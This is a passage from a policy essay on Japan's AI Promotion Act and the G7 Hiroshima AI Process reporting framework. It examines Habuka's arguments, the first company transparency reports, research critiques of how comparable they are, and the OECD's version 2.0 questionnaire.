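Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Habuka's October paper for CSIS describes the law as a cycle much like the one in agile governance. A headquarters led by the prime minister drafts a national AI plan, and public bodies, companies and citizens help carry it out. The government then studies new developments and cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and uses the findings to advise companies or change its policies.

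Companies have a duty to "endeavour" to cooperate, but there is no penalty if they don't. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still carry penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, Japanese news outlets reported that the government would probably be able to name companies publicly in serious cases.

Habuka suggested that the reporting framework "could potentially be utilized" when the government investigates advanced models under the Act. This would spare companies some duplicate work and give the reports an official use in at least one country. But the reports would have limited value as evidence. If officials were investigating a model that had helped someone write malware, the developer's report might describe how the company organises its testing, but it need not include that model's results, which officials would have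 to request separately. Bogen and colleagues describe the framework as a bird's-eye view of an institution, and many companies do not report on individual models.

The suggestion also conflicts somewhat with his February advice, because a company that expects investigators to read its public report has a reason to write less in it. The government could reduce this risk by promising to use the reports only as background, but Habuka does not discuss this.

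Habuka went further in the conclusion of the October paper, writing that the Hiroshima principles, the Code and the monitoring that followed "can be seen as a successful example" of Japan's approach to interoperability. The claim is fair if success means that governments with different laws agreed on one set of questions and companies from several countries answered them. It is too generous as a claim about interoperable rules, because the OECD does not oblige any government to accept a report in place of its own requirements, and a regulator would have good reason to refuse one, since nobody verifies the answers. Habuka himself treated interoperable rules as unfinished work and the framework as one place to do it.

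### Would foreign developers follow the guidance?

Habuka's case for voluntary governance depends partly on how Japanese companies behave. In the CSIS interview, he agreed that government encouragement is often effective in Japan and said that companies there may even be "too compliant". The expert committee had cited this in arguing against new regulation, which it feared would make companies too cautious. Habuka also saw a drawback, since companies that won't act without clear rules will struggle when the technology changes faster than the rules.

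Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, explains that companies comply because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support and stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. She argues that foreign companies could face restrictions or closer oversight if they ignored the guidelines, but gives no example.

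These pressures are probably weaker for a developer in California, which may have no close relationship with a Japanese ministry and may sell most of its services elsewhere. The six American pledges show that foreign companies will join a voluntary scheme, but the OECD estimated that the form for this one takes only three to four hours to complete. Delaying a profitable AI model because a guideline recommends more testing would be a far greater sacrifice, and a pledge to fill in a questionnaire is weak evidence that a company would make it. The voluntary approach could still work abroad if large customers or courts demanded compliance, as Habuka had suggested in 2024, but the pressure would then come from contracts and liability rather than from a habit of following guidance.

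### Did Habuka change his mind about audits and redress?

In 2024 Habuka proposed audits, certification and easier compensation for people harmed by AI. In his 2025 papers for CSIS, he stressed cooperation and light burdens on companies, and did not call for adding any of these measures to the reporting framework. The framework includes little of what he proposed in 2024. Companies must say whether they use independent experts to assess risks, but not how an injured person can obtain compensation.

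Habuka and Socol de la Osa repeated their call for redress in a journal article published in the same month as Habuka's advice against collecting information to criticise companies. They had finished the article before the American election and Japan's change of course, so the publication dates do not show whether he held both views at once or changed his position with the political climate.

The change of subject seems a better explanation. The 2024 proposals, which Habuka wrote with a co-author, were about what an international code should contain, while the 2025 papers mostly explain Japanese policy to an American audience. He was also still interested in checks. In October he asked who would be liable if a company used an AI system to meet a legal duty and the system malfunctioned, and he called for a framework to evaluate the safety of such systems. The 2021 agile governance report had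 also combined cooperation with outside checks.

Still, Habuka did not explain in 2025 how redress and the protection of openness would work together in the Hiroshima process. If a company discloses in its public report that it found bias in its hiring software, a rejected applicant might use the disclosure in court. That would help her obtain the redress he had proposed, but it would also punish the company for the openness he wanted to protect.

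## 2025 to 2026: What the first company reports showed and how the framework was revised

The evidence on how the reporting framework worked in practice comes from the OECD and two groups of researchers who have studied the company reports, not from Habuka. He and Socol de la Osa published their journal article two months before the first reports appeared, and in his October 2025 CSIS paper he called the monitoring a success without discussing any particular report. The reports are available on the OECD's website.

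### Who reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to its *G7 AI transparency reporting*. A timeline on the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) web page *Hiroshima AI Process* gives the date as 22 April, while Bogen and colleagues put it at the beginning of May. There were 24 reports by late November and 25 by 4 May 2026, which matches the first-round total in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. By then the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions, which means that far more governments supported the Hiroshima AI Process than organisations reported under it.

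Of the 24 organisations that had reported by November, Bogen and colleagues count nine in Japan, seven in the United States, two each in Canada and Germany, and one each in Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. The other three G7 members, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, had none. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. They included Microsoft, Google and a South Korean preparatory school. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped the OECD develop the framework took part. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that did not.

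The reports are between 9 and 60 pages long, and half have 17 pages or fewer. Japan supplied the most reports but none longer than 18 pages, while four of the seven American reports have at least 28. Language may explain part of the difference. At a Tokyo event in November 2025, a Japanese government adviser said that having to write in English put a considerable burden on Japanese companies (Tokyo College, The University of Tokyo, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, 2026).

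### What the reports contain

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito of the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, many organisations use red-teaming, and developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, so the public sees less of it. Watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large firms.

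The OECD also concluded that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. The evidence is weak because the analysis relies on the companies' own descriptions. A firm with a large compliance department could probably appear more advanced than an eight-person firm with better testing, simply by describing its work better.

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution published a study by Bogen and colleagues, with contributors from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The team read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff of major developers and deployers. Researchers were the largest group of survey respondents. Unlike the OECD, the team sought out people who had not reported. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in any detail, a low level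 of awareness for people who work on AI.

Their main criticism is that the reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might therefore read about tests on one supplier's diagnostic model and the other's general testing policy, and not know which product was safer.

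The reports also contain few numbers. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate the measures they already used from those they were planning or trying out. For example, a company that writes that independent experts test its models may mean every model or a trial with one.

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire. Many of its questions are about whether an organisation does something, so companies tended to answer, for instance, that they had a privacy policy, without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data. Longer reports were not necessarily more substantive either. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

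### Two answers to the same question

Anthropic and Microsoft handled the questionnaire very differently. The opening question asks how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Most of the report's other answers also refer readers to the hub.

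Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three model abilities that call for extra checks: giving significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, giving significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model that poses a low or medium risk in these areas with appropriate safeguards, but one that poses a high or critical risk must first go through further review and mitigation. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce sufficiently.

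Microsoft's answer is more useful to someone who reads only the report, but it doesn't explain what makes a risk unreasonable either. Readers learn that "significant capability uplift" matters, but not how much help counts as significant.

Anthropic's method is convenient because the company can keep one set of documents up to date for several audiences. But linked pages can change or disappear, as Bogen and colleagues point out. If Anthropic rewrites a page of its hub, a reader comparing its reports from two different years might follow both links to the same text and miss what had changed.

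Another question in the same section, which needs only a yes or no answer, is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies answered yes. These answers are easy to compare, but readers learn almost nothing from them about how either company uses the reports.

### Why companies took part and why they opposed rankings

Researchers in Japan asked the people who had written the reports about their reasons. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations. All 11 organisations were large; seven were Japanese and four American. The researchers could not arrange interviews with any of the smaller organisations or those from other countries, so the findings may not apply to those groups.

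The interviewees had written for five different audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own staff. This helps explain why the reports differ so much. An engineer at a corporate customer wants details of tests, while a student considering a job at the company may want a plain account of its values.

Many interviewees said the work had improved coordination inside their companies. Tokyo College, part of the University of Tokyo, recorded examples from speakers at the Tokyo event. Rakuten's representative said the report had given separate departments a shared understanding of what the company was doing with AI. ABEJA's representative said difficult questions had made him notice things he had overlooked. NTT received more inquiries from institutional investors after presenting its work at events. These are real benefits, but no speaker named an AI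 product that their company had changed as a result.

To start quickly, Koichi Takagi of KDDI replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and used ChatGPT and similar tools to draft the answers, which colleagues then reviewed. He said this worked well because companies reporting under the framework are reorganising information they have already published. That keeps the burden low, but it also limits what governments can learn. Habuka's 2023 programme had started with countries sharing incidents, but a company is unlikely to have published much about a fault known only to its staff.

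At a meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD also reported that participants feared rankings would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Habuka had called this problem "no good deed goes unpunished".

Without comparisons, however, a careful company gains little from reporting because outsiders can't tell it from a careless one. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They suggest letting readers filter the reports by type of organisation, size and topic. A customer could then compare how several developers protect personal data without anyone giving the companies an overall score.

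### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to CAIDP, G7 ministers had asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the reports easier to understand. The OECD tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to the informal task force that developed it. Agile governance calls for this kind of cooperation, but it also means that Microsoft helped write questions it has pledged to answer.

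Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). A retailer that uses another company's chatbot, for example, could explain how it supervises the chatbot and leave most questions about training to the developer. The form is also simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms. It takes account of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

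The opening question of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, for example, is still how an organisation defines or classifies risks, but it now comes with answers to tick, such as maintaining an internal taxonomy. The OECD has also removed the words "such as unreasonable risks", which ABEJA's representative had found hard to interpret.

Checkboxes will make it easier to count how many companies use a given method, but not to judge how well they use it. The G7 says in the Code that developers should not release systems that pose unreasonable risks, but with the difficult phrase removed, the opening question no longer prompts companies to say which risks they consider unreasonable.

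According to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD still does not verify the answers, although its staff may ask for supporting information, which they do not publish. Bogen and colleagues had recommended adding quantitative measures and identifying which parts of a report independent auditors had checked. The OECD mentions neither in its launch announcement.

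More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the time of the launch. The OECD's list included Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many of the others were newcomers, including the French companies Mistral AI and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. None of the first 24 organisations was French. The OECD asked organisations to submit their reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis. Those reports are the first chance to see how many organisations kept their pledges and whether the smaller firms gave informative answers.

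### Habuka's 2024 proposals and the results

The OECD revised the questionnaire but did not change the Code. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire still follows the Code's 11 actions, so it is not the "Hiroshima Code of Conduct 2.0" that Habuka and Socol de la Osa had wanted. The table compares their main proposals from the 2024 CSIS report with what the reporting framework offers.

| Proposal in 2024 | What the reporting framework offers |
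|---|---|
| A glossary and a way to identify advanced systems | A very broad definition of advanced AI; participants were still asking for a glossary in 2025 |
| A list of typical risks and tiers of systems | Each organisation describes its own way of classifying risks |
| Shared policies for risk management and security | Organisations report the standards they use, and version 2.0 connects to a catalogue of tools |
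| Reliable ways to mark AI-generated content | Organisations report their methods, but technical tools remain limited outside some large firms |
| A standard format for transparency reports | A common questionnaire since February 2025, more structured since May 2026 |
| Clear formats for sharing incidents | Organisations describe how they share incidents, but the 2025 questionnaire has no form for reporting each one |
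| Certification of high-risk advanced systems | None; the OECD states that a listing is not a certification |
| Repeated audits | Annual reports that the OECD does not audit |
| Limits on government use of AI | None; the framework collects reports and sets no limits |
| Coverage of deployers and a division of responsibility | Version 2.0 marks questions for deployers, but does not settle who is liable for harm |
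| Redress for people harmed by AI | No procedure for making a claim |

The framework has made the most progress on proposals that only require companies to describe what they do, and little or none on proposals that would require someone to check the companies or give people rights against them. Outside the framework, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

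Habuka's claim of success is strongest for the standard format. Organisations in eight countries with different AI laws answered the same questions, and several found the work useful. The G7 also wanted to monitor whether companies apply the Code. The OECD can't do that from the first reports, because they don't show whether companies do what they describe or whether they started doing it because of the Code.

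Common reporting also has not made national rules interoperable. The OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". This applies even in Japan, where Ema told companies at the Tokyo event that a report does not by itself satisfy the AI Promotion Act, though it may help them prepare.
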